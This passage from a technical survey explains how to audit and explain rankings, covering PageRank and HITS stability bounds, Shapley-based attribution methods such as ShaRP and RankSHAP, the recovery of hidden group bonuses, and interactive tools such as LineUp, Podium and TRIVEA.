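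*Graph Ranking Auditing* also lets f be a weighted sum of the scores instead of the sum of squares. An analyst who gives one node a weight of 1 and all others 0 can find which links contribute most to that node's score. The method also handles networks whose nodes or links have attributes, by turning each attribute into an extra node. It can be applied to groups of connected networks too, such as co-author networks from different conferences.

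The results were less consistent for these structures. On ordinary networks, AURORA did better than choosing elements at random, by number of links, or by PageRank or HITS scores. On the network of conferences, choosing the nodes with the highest PageRank scores did slightly better than AURORA. On the networks with attributes, AURORA often chose the same elements as the simple methods. Wang, Kang and colleagues say this is because a few attribute nodes have very many links. In one citation network, 82% of all links led to attribute nodes.

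### What theory says about stability

Before these tools existed, researchers studied how much a small change to a graph could alter a ranking. *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (Ng, Zheng and Jordan, 2001) gives conditions under which PageRank and HITS are stable, with examples of what happens when those conditions fail. For PageRank, the importance of the nodes whose outgoing links change limits how much the scores can change.

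A bound of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Let r and A be the scores and link weights before the change, and r̃ and Ã those after it. Subtracting one PageRank formula from the other gives

r̃ − r = cÃ(r̃ − r) + c(Ã − A)r

Let D be the total change in the scores, ignoring signs, and let R be the combined original score of the nodes whose outgoing links changed. Multiplying by Ã cannot increase the total, and each altered node can redirect at most its whole score, which counts twice because one node loses what another gains. So D ≤ cD + 2cR, and therefore

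D ≤ 2cR/(1 − c)

With c = 0.85, D is at most 11.3 times R. If a page with a score of 0.00001 changes its links, the changes in all pages' scores add up to at most 0.000113. Any two pages whose scores differ by more than that stay in the same order, so an analyst can rule out many changes in order without rerunning the ranking.

The bound is much less useful for removing a node from a dense graph. Removing a node changes the outgoing links of every node that linked to it. Facebook users in the sample have about 202 links on average, so if scores are roughly equal, an average user's neighbours hold about 28% of the total score. The bound then allows a change of more than 3, but two sets of scores that each add up to 1 can't differ by more than 2. The bound therefore doesn't limit the effect of a typical removal in this network, and the analyst has to remove the node and recompute the scores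 to measure it.

Stable scores also do not guarantee a stable order. Lempel and Moran prove this with a graph in which two pages, A and B, each link to a separate group of n pages. Another page, y, can link to either A or B, and one more page exchanges links with all the others to keep the graph connected. If y links to A, every page in A's group outranks every page in B's group. Moving y's link to B barely changes the scores, but the two groups' scores are so close that their order reverses. When the groups are large, this reverses the order of about half of all pairs of pages, although y ranks below every page it affects.

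HITS scores can also be unstable. Suppose four pages link only to page a and three other pages link only to page b. HITS gives a all the authority and b none. If two more pages link to b, b gets all the authority and a gets none. Ng and colleagues' bound for HITS depends on the eigengap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix that records which pages have hubs in common. In this example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 3 before the change and 5 and 4 after it, so the gap is only 1 and two added links are enough to reverse the result. Lempel and Moran found that a small change can reverse the HITS ranking even in a well-connected graph.

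These are worst cases, and Lempel and Moran say they do not necessarily represent the typical web graph. *Stability and Similarity of Link Analysis Ranking Algorithms* (Donato, Leonardi and Tsaparas, 2008) proves that, under certain assumptions, HITS is very likely to be stable on a broad class of random graphs. For PageRank, Lempel and Moran credit Chien and colleagues with showing that adding a link to a page always raises that page's score and never lowers its position.

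The gaps between scores depend on the ranking method. Chartier and colleagues, cited by Xie and colleagues, compared the sensitivity of the PageRank, Colley and Massey methods for ranking sports teams. To see why the methods can differ, suppose four teams each play one another once and the stronger team always wins. For PageRank, each team links to the teams that beat it.

| Team | PageRank score | Colley score |
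|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.250 |

The Colley scores are evenly spaced. The PageRank scores are 0.207 apart at the top but only 0.038 apart at the bottom, and in a longer list the lower scores are even closer together, so a small disturbance is more likely to reorder the bottom of a PageRank list than the top. The sensitivity index counts moves at the bottom as much as moves at the top, so a high index may mean only that many unimportant nodes changed places. Xie and colleagues' charts of the top k positions help an analyst check whether this happened.

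## How can a ranking model's output be attributed to its features?

Many rankings use no links. An admissions office can calculate a score from each applicant's marks and sort the scores. A search engine can use learning to rank, which means training a model on examples of good orderings. Someone who came 30th in such a ranking may want to know which features were responsible. Even when the score is a weighted sum, the weights can be a misleading guide to this.

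*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight university applicants. Each applicant's score is 0.4 × GPA + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay, where GPA is the average school grade and SAT is a standardised test result.

| Applicant | GPA | SAT | Essay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
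| Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Ranking by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, although the essay has the smallest weight. Each of the top six applicants has GPA and SAT marks that add up to 9 and contribute 3.6 to the score, so the essay determines their order. Eli, Fay, Leo and Osi all have 3 for the essay, and Eli takes fourth place because ties are broken alphabetically.

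If Dia's essay mark rises from 4 to 5, Dia's score rises from 4.4 to 4.6, but Dia stays third, tied with Bob and Cal and listed after them. With a mark of 4.5, Dia would be third without a tie. A feature's weight determines how much the feature changes the score. Its influence on the order also depends on how much the feature varies between items and how far apart their scores are.

### The Shapley value

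Most recent attribution methods for rankings use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and a value function v(S) gives the winnings when the model has only the features in the set S. With n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the features join in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds, over all orders of joining. Two features can join in only two orders, so

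φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Suppose a housing site scores each flat by adding its price mark and its location mark. One flat has 3 for price and 2 for location, while a typical flat has 1 for each. To leave out a feature, the analyst replaces the flat's mark for that feature with the typical one. The site also lists two other flats, with scores of 4.5 and 2.5.

| Features kept | Score | Position |
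|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 3 |
| Price | 4 | 2 |
| Location | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |

If v is the score, price receives ½(4 − 2) + ½(5 − 3) = 2 and location receives ½(3 − 2) + ½(5 − 4) = 1. If v is the number of places gained, each feature receives ½(3 − 2) + ½(2 − 1) = 1. Price gets two-thirds of the credit for the score but half the credit for the position, although the flat, model and formula are the same.

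Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, list four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between v with all the features and v with none.
- Missingness: a feature that never changes v receives zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount receive the same attribution.
- Monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one model as in another, its attribution is at least as large in the first model.

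These properties ensure that the formula divides v fairly. They don't ensure that v measures what the analyst wants to know.

The analyst also has to decide how to leave a feature out. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) describes a long-standing disagreement about how to fill in the missing values. Some researchers draw them from the whole dataset. Others draw them only from cases that resemble the one under study in the remaining features, because ignoring correlations can produce unrealistic cases. The choice matters most when features are strongly related. If a model uses only x₁, but x₂ always equals x₁, the first approach gives all the credit to x₁, while the second splits it equally because knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁. Hu and colleagues report no consensus and cite the view that the choice depends on the application.

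### Explaining one item's position

ShaRP is an open-source Python library that explains the result for one item at a time. It replaces some of the item's feature values with those of another item, puts this hybrid into the ranking in place of the original, and records the outcome, which can be the item's score, its position or its presence in the top k. It repeats this with other items and other sets of features, then applies the Shapley formula to the average outcomes.

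For Dia, the exact calculation gives the following contributions, where a positive number means a higher score, a better position or a greater chance of a top-four place.

| Feature | Score | Position, with ties in alphabetical order | Position, with tied applicants sharing the higher place | Presence in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA | +0.34 | +1.43 | +1.43 | +0.38 |
| SAT | −0.11 | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.05 |
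| Essay | +0.11 | +0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

When ties are broken alphabetically, a hybrid that takes all its marks from another applicant ranks 4.29th on average. Dia ranked third, so the contributions add up to 1.29 places. GPA matters most for Dia, who has the top mark for it, even though the essay determines the order of the top six. The essay's contribution to Dia's position changes sign depending on how ties are broken, so an analyst should find out which rule a program uses before interpreting small contributions.

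Pliatsika and colleagues applied ShaRP to CSRankings, which ranks 189 computer science departments in the United States by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M ranked 34th. From the middle of the list, at 94.5, systems research moved it up 20.78 places, artificial intelligence 19.52, interdisciplinary work 18.71 and theory 1.95, to 33.54. In the attribution of its score, interdisciplinary work contributed the most and theory lowered it. A likely reason for the difference is that a few very productive departments raise the average. Over 70% of departments score below the average, so a department can be below average in theory and still ahead of most others.

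Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that Texas A&M should concentrate on systems to improve its position, and on interdisciplinary work and artificial intelligence to improve its score. The attributions are weak support for this advice. Those for systems and interdisciplinary work differ by only about two places in a list of 189. More importantly, an attribution compares the department's present output with that of other departments, but the advice depends on what would happen if the department published more. An analyst could test this directly by raising the department's publication count in one area and ranking the departments again.

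ShaRP can also explain why one item ranks above another by taking the replacement values only from the other item. For example, Georgia Tech came fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford had higher figures for artificial intelligence, theory and interdisciplinary work. Georgia Tech's advantage in systems, 7.8 against 5.4, accounted for about five places and outweighed the other differences.

Hu and colleagues' method, PREF-SHAP, also explains pairs, but for models that compare items directly without scoring them. Such a model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single ranking fits its preferences. PREF-SHAP leaves out the same feature from both items at once, so a feature that favours A over B by some amount counts against B by the same amount when the user reverses the pair.

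### Does an explanation of position help people?

Pliatsika and colleagues asked 13 students and staff 22 questions each about CSRankings. The seven who saw attributions for position answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the six who saw attributions for the score. The first group was also slightly more confident, averaging 4.15 against 3.90 on a five-point scale. Some people in the second group grew suspicious of the ranking because departments with almost identical scores were several places apart.

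The difference is little more than one question per person, and with groups this small it could be chance. The questions were also about positions, which gave the first group an advantage. Pliatsika and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

They also measured fidelity, or how closely the attributions and the average outcome add up to the item's actual outcome. ShaRP scored 1.00 on average, but this is little evidence that its explanations are good, because the efficiency property guarantees a perfect score for any exact Shapley value, even one with an unsuitable value function. Fidelity is more useful for checking shortcuts in the calculation. With ten features and data on about 3,500 people in Alaska, one exact explanation took 33 minutes. Sampling 20 people and reusing stored predictions reduced this to about nine seconds, with a fidelity of 0.994.

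### From LIME to attributions for a whole list

A search engine's developers may care more about the order of all the results than about one page's position. Early methods for explaining that order adapted LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered inputs. Chowdhury and colleagues describe three of these methods.

EXS (Singh and Anand, 2019) treats ranking as classification. It deletes words from one document at a time and records whether the altered document would still rank in the top k. It then runs LIME on these yes-or-no results and adds up the word weights for the top k documents. LIRME (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) gave practical rules for using LIME in search, such as choosing a varied set of altered documents. RankLIME (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) compares whole lists and fits a simple model to reproduce the ranker's order. Chowdhury and colleagues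 have since objected that EXS and RankLIME can return contradictory attributions when the user changes the methods' settings. Interactive tools such as TRIVEA show attributions for rankings in linked charts.

The Shapley value needs a single number for each set of features, so a method for whole lists must reduce an ordering to one number. Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

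Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If a list of four items changes from A, B, C, D to D, A, B, C, three of the six pairs reverse and τ is 0.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures the quality of a list when each document has a relevance grade. It first calculates

DCG = Σ relⱼ / log₂(j + 1)

where relⱼ is the grade of the document in position j. The denominator grows down the list, so a relevant document counts for less in a lower position. NDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, which gives a number from 0 to 1. For three documents with grades 3, 2 and 0, the two measures compare as follows.

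| Grades from top to bottom | τ with the best order | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 0, 2, 3 | −1 | 0.65 |

Swapping the top two documents has the same effect on τ as swapping the bottom two, but NDCG penalises the swap at the top more.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) masks some features in every document, ranks the documents again, and uses τ as the value function to measure agreement with the ranker's original order. RankSHAP also leaves features out of every document but measures the NDCG of the new order. Both methods change the ranker's input, unlike activation patching, which changes its internal activations.

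The choice of measure can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose human judges consider document A relevant and B irrelevant, but one feature makes the ranker put B first. Without that feature, A would come first. An auditor looking for the cause of the ranking needs τ, which gives the feature 1 − (−1) = +2 because it is responsible for the ranker's order. A developer trying to improve the results needs NDCG with the judges' labels, which gives the feature 0.63 − 1 = −0.37 because it makes the list worse.

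Human relevance labels are often unavailable, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest taking relevance from the ranker's own scores, from users' clicks, or from BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. If relevance comes from the ranker's own scores, its original list has an NDCG of 1 by definition, so RankSHAP explains the ranker's order much as RankingSHAP does, but with more emphasis on the top of the list.

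### A hiring model with a known bias

Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on a hiring model they had written, so they knew how it worked. The model converts grades from different universities to one scale, then adds up marks for skills, experience and grades. It multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job requirements, except for graduates of one favoured university. It multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of another university.

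In one list, an unqualified graduate of the favoured university scores 2.27 and comes first, ahead of a qualified candidate with 2.18. RankingSHAP gave a high attribution to the university and a low one to the job requirements, which is a useful warning. In another list, a graduate of the penalised university has the best marks but drops from first to third because the penalty cuts the total from 2.27 to 1.59. RankingSHAP gave the university more weight here than in an ordinary list, whereas an average of SHAP values for the individual scores did not.

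The two methods also disagreed on a list in which every candidate met the requirements. The requirements could not affect the order, and RankingSHAP gave them an attribution close to zero. The score-based method still ranked them as the most important feature, because meeting them raises everyone's score tenfold.

However, a high attribution for the university does not prove bias. RankingSHAP also gave the university a higher attribution when candidates came from countries with different grading scales, because the model needed to know the university to interpret the grades. Heuss and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attributions across lists and examining unusual ones. An analyst still has to find out how the model used the feature in those cases.

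They also tested the method on rankers trained with two public datasets, which have 46 and 136 features. On the larger one, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.7 positions from their true rank, compared with 13.2 for the better version of RankLIME. The true ranks came from a much longer calculation of the same Shapley values with the same value function, so the test shows that RankingSHAP estimates these values accurately, but not whether τ is the right thing to measure.

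### How well did RankSHAP do?

Chowdhury and colleagues used words as features and took 250 queries each from MS MARCO (passages and Bing searches) and Robust04 (news articles). To test an explanation, they scored each document by adding up the attributions of its words, sorted the documents by this score, and calculated τ between this order and the ranker's. They call this result fidelity too, but their test is harder than ShaRP's because the Shapley formula does not guarantee a good result.

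For the top ten MS MARCO results from a ranker based on the language model BERT, fidelity was as follows.

| Method | Fidelity | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | about 80% |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | about 73% |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | about 71% |
| EXS | 0.36 | 68% |
| Random attributions | 0.12 | 56% |

For explanations of the top 100 results, RankSHAP's fidelity fell to 0.39 and RankingSHAP's to 0.28. Replacing the relevance grades with BM25 scores lowered RankSHAP's fidelity for the top ten from 0.59 to 0.54, which still beat the other methods.

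The test doesn't quite match what the attributions mean. A word that correctly pushes irrelevant documents down the list improves the list's quality, so RankSHAP can give the word a positive attribution. The test would then use that attribution to move the same documents up. A single number per word can't represent both how much the word matters to the list and whether it moves the documents containing it up or down.

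Some of RankSHAP's published figures also need checking. Its six results for the BERT ranker are identical on MS MARCO and Robust04 to two decimal places, and so are its six results for the T5 ranker. The two datasets have different queries and documents, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The paper also gives two averages for RankSHAP's advantage in fidelity over RankingSHAP, 25.78% and 16.7%.

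In a study, 30 participants each saw ten sets of five passages with a bar chart of word attributions. They had to put the passages in the ranker's order and guess the query. The table below gives their average agreement with the ranker (τ) and the similarity of their guesses to the real query, rated from 0 to 1 by the language model GPT-4.

| Attributions shown | Agreement on order | Similarity of query |
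|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The results suggest that sensible attributions help. People who saw random ones still reached an agreement of 0.23, probably by judging the passages themselves, but all four methods did much better. The evidence that RankSHAP is better than RankingSHAP is much weaker. Chowdhury and colleagues claim a 19.1% improvement in agreement over the strongest alternative, but 0.56 is only about 8% more than 0.52, and 19.1% matches the improvement over RankLIME. Five passages form ten pairs, so the lead over RankingSHAP is about a fifth of a pair, and each method had only about 60 trials. The paper also claims an advantage of at least 30.9% for the guessed queries, but the figures for RankSHAP and RankingSHAP differ by 19%.

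### The dispute over axioms and individual positions

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that practitioners should prefer RankSHAP because EXS, RankLIME and RankingSHAP violate all four Shapley axioms. This objection is reasonable for EXS and RankLIME, which use LIME's weights and are not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms, but it does not hold for RankingSHAP as Heuss and colleagues define it. Their method calculates τ for each set of features and passes the result to the ordinary SHAP procedure, so it satisfies the axioms, as they point out. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a different formula, in which τ compares the ranker's order with a surrogate model's.

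Their example for missingness has a similar problem. τ compares pairs of documents, so adding an irrelevant feature doesn't change the number of pairs, although they suggest it could. If the order doesn't change either, τ stays the same and the feature receives zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues also stress that NDCG is a sum of separate contributions from each document. The Shapley axioms don't require this, because the formula divides credit among features and works with any numerical value function. NDCG also fails one of the paper's own conditions for a good measure, that raising a document's relevance should never lower the result. A list with grades 3 and 0 has an NDCG of 1. If the second grade rises to 4, the documents are in the wrong order and NDCG falls to 0.94. This doesn't affect a single explanation, where the grades stay fixed, but it undermines the claim that the axioms single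 out NDCG.

Pliatsika and colleagues argue that methods for whole lists are unsuitable where each person needs an explanation, as in hiring or lending, and that RankSHAP's dependence on relevance to a query limits its use. An earlier version, *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), was less critical and only called the two kinds of method "not directly comparable".

The objection about relevance is fair. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge part of it when they warn that grades inferred from clicks carry over biases in the click records, such as a preference for recent items. The objection about individuals is less convincing against RankingSHAP, because Heuss and colleagues had already suggested replacing τ with the change in one document's position.

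Even then, the two methods would measure different things. ShaRP changes one applicant's marks, while RankingSHAP masks a feature for every applicant. If only Dia's GPA were changed, to Osi's 3, Dia would score 3.6 and fall from third place to seventh. If the admissions office ignored GPA for all applicants, Dia would fall only to fourth, behind Eli. An applicant who wants to improve needs the first result, while an office revising its formula needs the second.

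### Attributing a ranking to its weights

The office may also want to know how much its choice of weights affected the result. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026) apply the Shapley value with the weights as the players. They replace a weight, rather than an applicant's marks, with other values that someone could have chosen.

In their example, each row's score is a weighted sum of its two numbers. The four rows are (20, 26), (30, 13), (40, 0) and (0, 39). Each weight was equally likely to be 1 or 2, and both are actually 1.

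| Weights | Order of rows | Pairs reversed | Position of row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the value function is minus the number of reversed pairs, both weights receive 3/4. They are equally responsible for the order, which depends only on whether the two weights are equal. For the position of row 4, where a positive number means nearer the top of the list, the first weight receives 3/8 and the second −9/8. Row 4 comes first only when the first weight is 1 and the second is 2, so setting the second weight to 1 lowered row 4, while setting the first to 1 did not.

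Standke and colleagues also worked out when a computer can calculate these values exactly in a reasonable time. With only a few columns, it can try every combination of weights. With many columns and a weighted sum, exact calculation is feasible for reversed pairs and for one row's position if the numbers are small integers, but not in general. It is infeasible for the largest move of any row and for membership of the top k, even with small integers. Random sampling approximates the values well in all these cases, so the limits on exact calculation matter less in practice.

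### Inferring hidden bonuses from a published ranking

All these methods need the scoring formula or a ranker that the analyst can run again. An outside auditor may have only the candidates' marks and the final order. Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, try to recover the formula from these, including extra points that the organisation gave to some groups without disclosing who belonged to them. They assume that

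score = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + the bonus for the candidate's group

Their example has eight university applicants. The university counts the entrance test twice and gives five extra points to applicants from underprivileged backgrounds.

| Applicant | Entrance test | SAT | Score before bonus | Bonus | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 24.0 | 0 | 1 |
| c3 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 23.0 | 0 | 2 |
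| c1 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 21.6 | 0 | 3 |
| c5 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 5 | 4 |
| c6 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 5 | 5 |
| c7 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 18.2 | 0 | 6 |
| c4 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 18.0 | 0 | 7 |
| c8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 8 |

An auditor who sees only the marks and positions can infer that applicant c5 received a bonus. Applicant c4 has better marks than c5 in both tests but comes three places lower, and no positive weights can produce that order. Comparing c7 with c6 shows that c6 also received a bonus.

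Yan and colleagues find the rest by turning the ranking into a list of constraints. Each candidate's score must exceed the next candidate's by a small margin, each candidate can belong to at most one bonus group, and only a limited number of candidates can receive bonuses. Without this limit, any ranking would be possible, because every candidate could have a private bonus. A standard solver then searches for weights, bonuses and group members that satisfy all the constraints. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

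The solver nevertheless worked on real exam marks from about 385,000 candidates for India's engineering colleges in 2009. Yan and colleagues added four points to women's scores, then used the solver to explain the resulting order without including the bonus in its input. It found a solution for 300,000 candidates within half an hour and recovered the bonus and its recipients exactly. With a second bonus, for candidates from underprivileged categories, it found one for 275,000.

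This test had a known answer, and the researchers had used the same kind of formula that the program looks for. A real ranking may leave more doubt about which formula produced it. In the example with eight applicants, any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 points gives the same order if the weights stay the same. Giving c8 no bonus also gives the same order, since c8 comes last either way. A long list with close scores narrows the range, but a formula that fits isn't necessarily the one the university used.

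Yan and colleagues suggest that if no formula fits, this is evidence that the organisation broke a rule requiring equal bonuses within each group. The organisation could also have used a curved scale, considered an interview that the auditor doesn't know about, or made a mistake. The program identifies people who seem to have received extra points but doesn't show why, so an auditor would need information about their backgrounds to link the bonus to a group.

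### Rankers with a readable formula

An organisation can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a model that people can read. A generalised additive model calculates

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each fⱼ is a curve that training fits to one feature. A curve can rise steeply at first and then level off, so the model is more flexible than a weighted sum, but a person can still see each feature's effect on a chart. Chowdhury and colleagues mention a version for learning to rank, which Zhuang and colleagues developed in 2020, and report that a few straight segments can replace each curve with little loss of accuracy.

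A score is easy to attribute in an additive model because each feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average over the comparison data. The program can compute this without fitting a surrogate model or testing combinations of features. However, the model can capture interactions between features only if its designers add terms for them.

Positions are still hard to explain, because they depend on the other items. The admissions formula is a simple additive model, but its weights alone did not show that the essay would determine the order. For any two applicants, though, subtracting one score from the other term by term shows exactly why one is ahead. Dia is 0.4 points ahead of Eli on GPA, 0.4 behind on SAT and 0.2 ahead on the essay, so Dia leads by 0.2 overall.

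## What do interactive tools for explaining rankings show?

Only someone who has the admissions formula can compare Dia with Eli term by term. Many organisations keep their formulas secret. Sometimes no formula exists yet, because the person making the ranking knows which items they prefer but not why. LineUp displays a formula the user already has or is designing. Podium infers one from items the user has put in order. TRIVEA imitates a published ranking whose formula is hidden.

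### LineUp: adjusting a known formula

*LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) presents a ranking as a table with a row for each item. It converts every attribute to a scale from 0 to 1 and scores each item by a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. Each row contains a stacked bar with one segment per attribute. The width of a column's header represents the attribute's weight, so the user can drag the header wider to make the attribute count for more. The segments then stretch and the rows reorder.

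If the admissions office plotted GPA first, SAT second and the essay last, the first two segments would end at the same point for each of the top six applicants, so the essay's effect on their order would be easy to see. The user can also align the rows by any attribute, or sort each row's segments by length.

To see how new weights would affect the ranking, the user takes a snapshot, which copies the formula into a second set of columns, and edits the weights there. Lines connect each item's old and new positions. If the office raised GPA's weight to 0.6 and cut SAT's to 0.2, Dia's line would rise from third place to first and Eli's would fall from fourth to sixth.

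Gratzl and colleagues demonstrate this with the QS World University Ranking. Its publisher discloses the weights: 40% for academic reputation, 20% each for citations and the staff-to-student ratio, 10% for employer reputation, and 5% each for international staff and international students. In their example, a prospective student removes citations and employer reputation, adds a score for arts and humanities, and compares the result with the official ranking.

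Converting marks to a common scale can change a formula without warning. By default, LineUp takes the limits of each scale from the data. If it sets the lowest mark to 0 and the highest to 1, a one-point difference in GPA is worth half the scale, because the applicants' GPAs run from 3 to 5, but a one-point difference in the essay mark is worth only a third. A ninth applicant with 4 for GPA, 4 for SAT and 5 for the essay would tie with Eli under the office's formula. With this scaling, the same weights would put the applicant below Eli, level with Kat. The user can prevent this by setting the same limits for all three marks. LineUp flags some other choices, with hatching on bars that use a non-linear scale and dashed borders where it has filled in a missing value.

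Eight researchers and students tried LineUp on 12 tasks after about 25 minutes of introduction and practice. They completed the tasks successfully, mostly quickly. They expected LineUp to save time compared with Excel, but they did not use Excel in the study. One Excel expert and one Tableau expert had tried the tasks beforehand and had trouble with the what-if questions, but Gratzl and colleagues did not formally time them.

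LineUp can also show what happens when a weight changes, but users have to search for themselves to find how much an attribute would have to change for an item to reach a given position. Gratzl and colleagues left that problem for future work. The current software library, LineUp.js, is advertised as supporting more than a million rows.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes an interface for language-model leaderboards with adjustable weights. People building applications can select and weight the categories of prompt that matter to them. A leaderboard with a single overall score also weights these categories, but implicitly, through the mix of prompts in its data.

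### Podium: inferring weights from dragged rows

Setting weights is hard for people who have never thought about them. In *Podium*, Wall, Das and colleagues describe someone who prefers a Toyota Camry to a Honda Civic but cannot put a number on the importance of fuel economy, power or price. Users give Podium their preference, and it calculates the weights.

1. The user drags some rows of a table into the preferred order.
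2. For every pair of these rows, Podium subtracts one row's attribute values from the other's. It labels the difference +1 if the user prefers the first row and −1 otherwise.
3. A learning-to-rank method called Ranking SVM looks for a list of weights w that makes w · (dᵢ − dⱼ) positive whenever the user prefers row dᵢ to row dⱼ.
4. Podium gives every row in the table the score w · d and sorts the table by it.

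When no weights can satisfy every preference, Podium allows some violations, penalises them, and displays the user's order beside the model's so that the user can see which preferences the model's order violates.

The opposite problem, that a few preferences usually fit many different weights, is harder to notice. Suppose a user puts flat A above flat B and B above C, and says nothing about D. Higher marks are better.

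| Flat | Price mark | Location mark | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Both sets of weights reproduce the user's order, but D comes third with one and first with the other. Ranking SVM chooses the weights that separate the preferred items from the others by the widest margin. Here it would choose 0.75 for price and 0.25 for location, which puts D third. That choice depends on the prices and locations of the three flats, and the user has expressed no view on it.

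Podium's own example has the same weakness. A football fan drags five American college teams into order, and Podium fits weights for 12 statistics. The resulting ranking of 128 teams keeps the five in the fan's order, at positions 5, 50, 56, 96 and 125. After a small correction, the fan concludes that the favourite teams owe their success mainly to defence. Five teams provide only ten pairwise comparisons, so quite different weights might have fitted the fan's order equally well.

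When the user has marked fewer than five rows, Podium adds neighbouring rows to the training data. Wall and colleagues assume that someone who moves a row has also judged the rows above and below its new position, but they acknowledge that they do not know how often this is true.

Four visualisation experts tried Podium on a list of films. One discovered an unconscious preference for newer films, while another doubted that the model was working properly. A third, whose corrections the model kept undoing, compared the experience to "having an argument with the model". Two of the four moved unseen films down the list. Podium cannot distinguish unfamiliarity from dislike, so it would have calculated its weights as if they disliked those films.

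Wall and colleagues also apply Podium to rankings made by others. In the final 2014 standings of one football conference, it gave 26% of the weight to points scored. League standings depend on wins and losses, so this figure reflects which statistics go with winning, not how the standings were compiled. The same caution applies to any attempt to recover a formula from a published ranking.

### TRIVEA: imitating a hidden formula

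*TRIVEA* (Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a five-step method for people who have a ranking and some data about the ranked items but no access to the formula. The intended users include university administrators who want to know why their university fell in the ranking and students choosing where to apply.

1. Collect several years of published positions, along with the available attributes of each item.
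2. Train several learning-to-rank models to reproduce the positions.
3. Compare each model's ranking with the published one.
4. Run LIME on each model's scores to estimate how much each attribute contributed to each item's score.
5. Average the contributions over a range of positions, such as 51 to 100, and sort the attributes by the result.

Step 4 uses scores instead of positions because an item's score can change without changing its position. If the first-place item leads by 0.9 to 0.7, it stays first when its score drops by 0.1, and it cannot move up however much its score rises. With positions, LIME would be fitting a line to mostly zeros and a few falls, which is a poor basis for an explanation. Scores can move in both directions, so LIME can measure the effect of each attribute.

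The drawback is that an attribute can look important without affecting anyone's rank, as the job requirements did in the hiring model. Pliatsika and colleagues' Shapley-based method avoids this problem and also works with learned rankers.

#### How well do the models fit?

Yuan and colleagues trained six models on the Times Higher Education ranking, using ten attributes of 818 universities from 2011 to 2016. They measured how well the models matched the top of the ranking using NDCG and precision, the share of a model's top ten that are also in the actual top ten.

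| Model | NDCG for the top ten | Precision for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSVM | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| LambdaMART | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MART | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| RankBoost | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Coordinate Ascent | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| ListNet | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Even a perfect LIME explanation of ListNet would be almost useless to a university. ListNet puts the wrong universities at the top, so the factors that drive its ranking have little to do with the published ranking.

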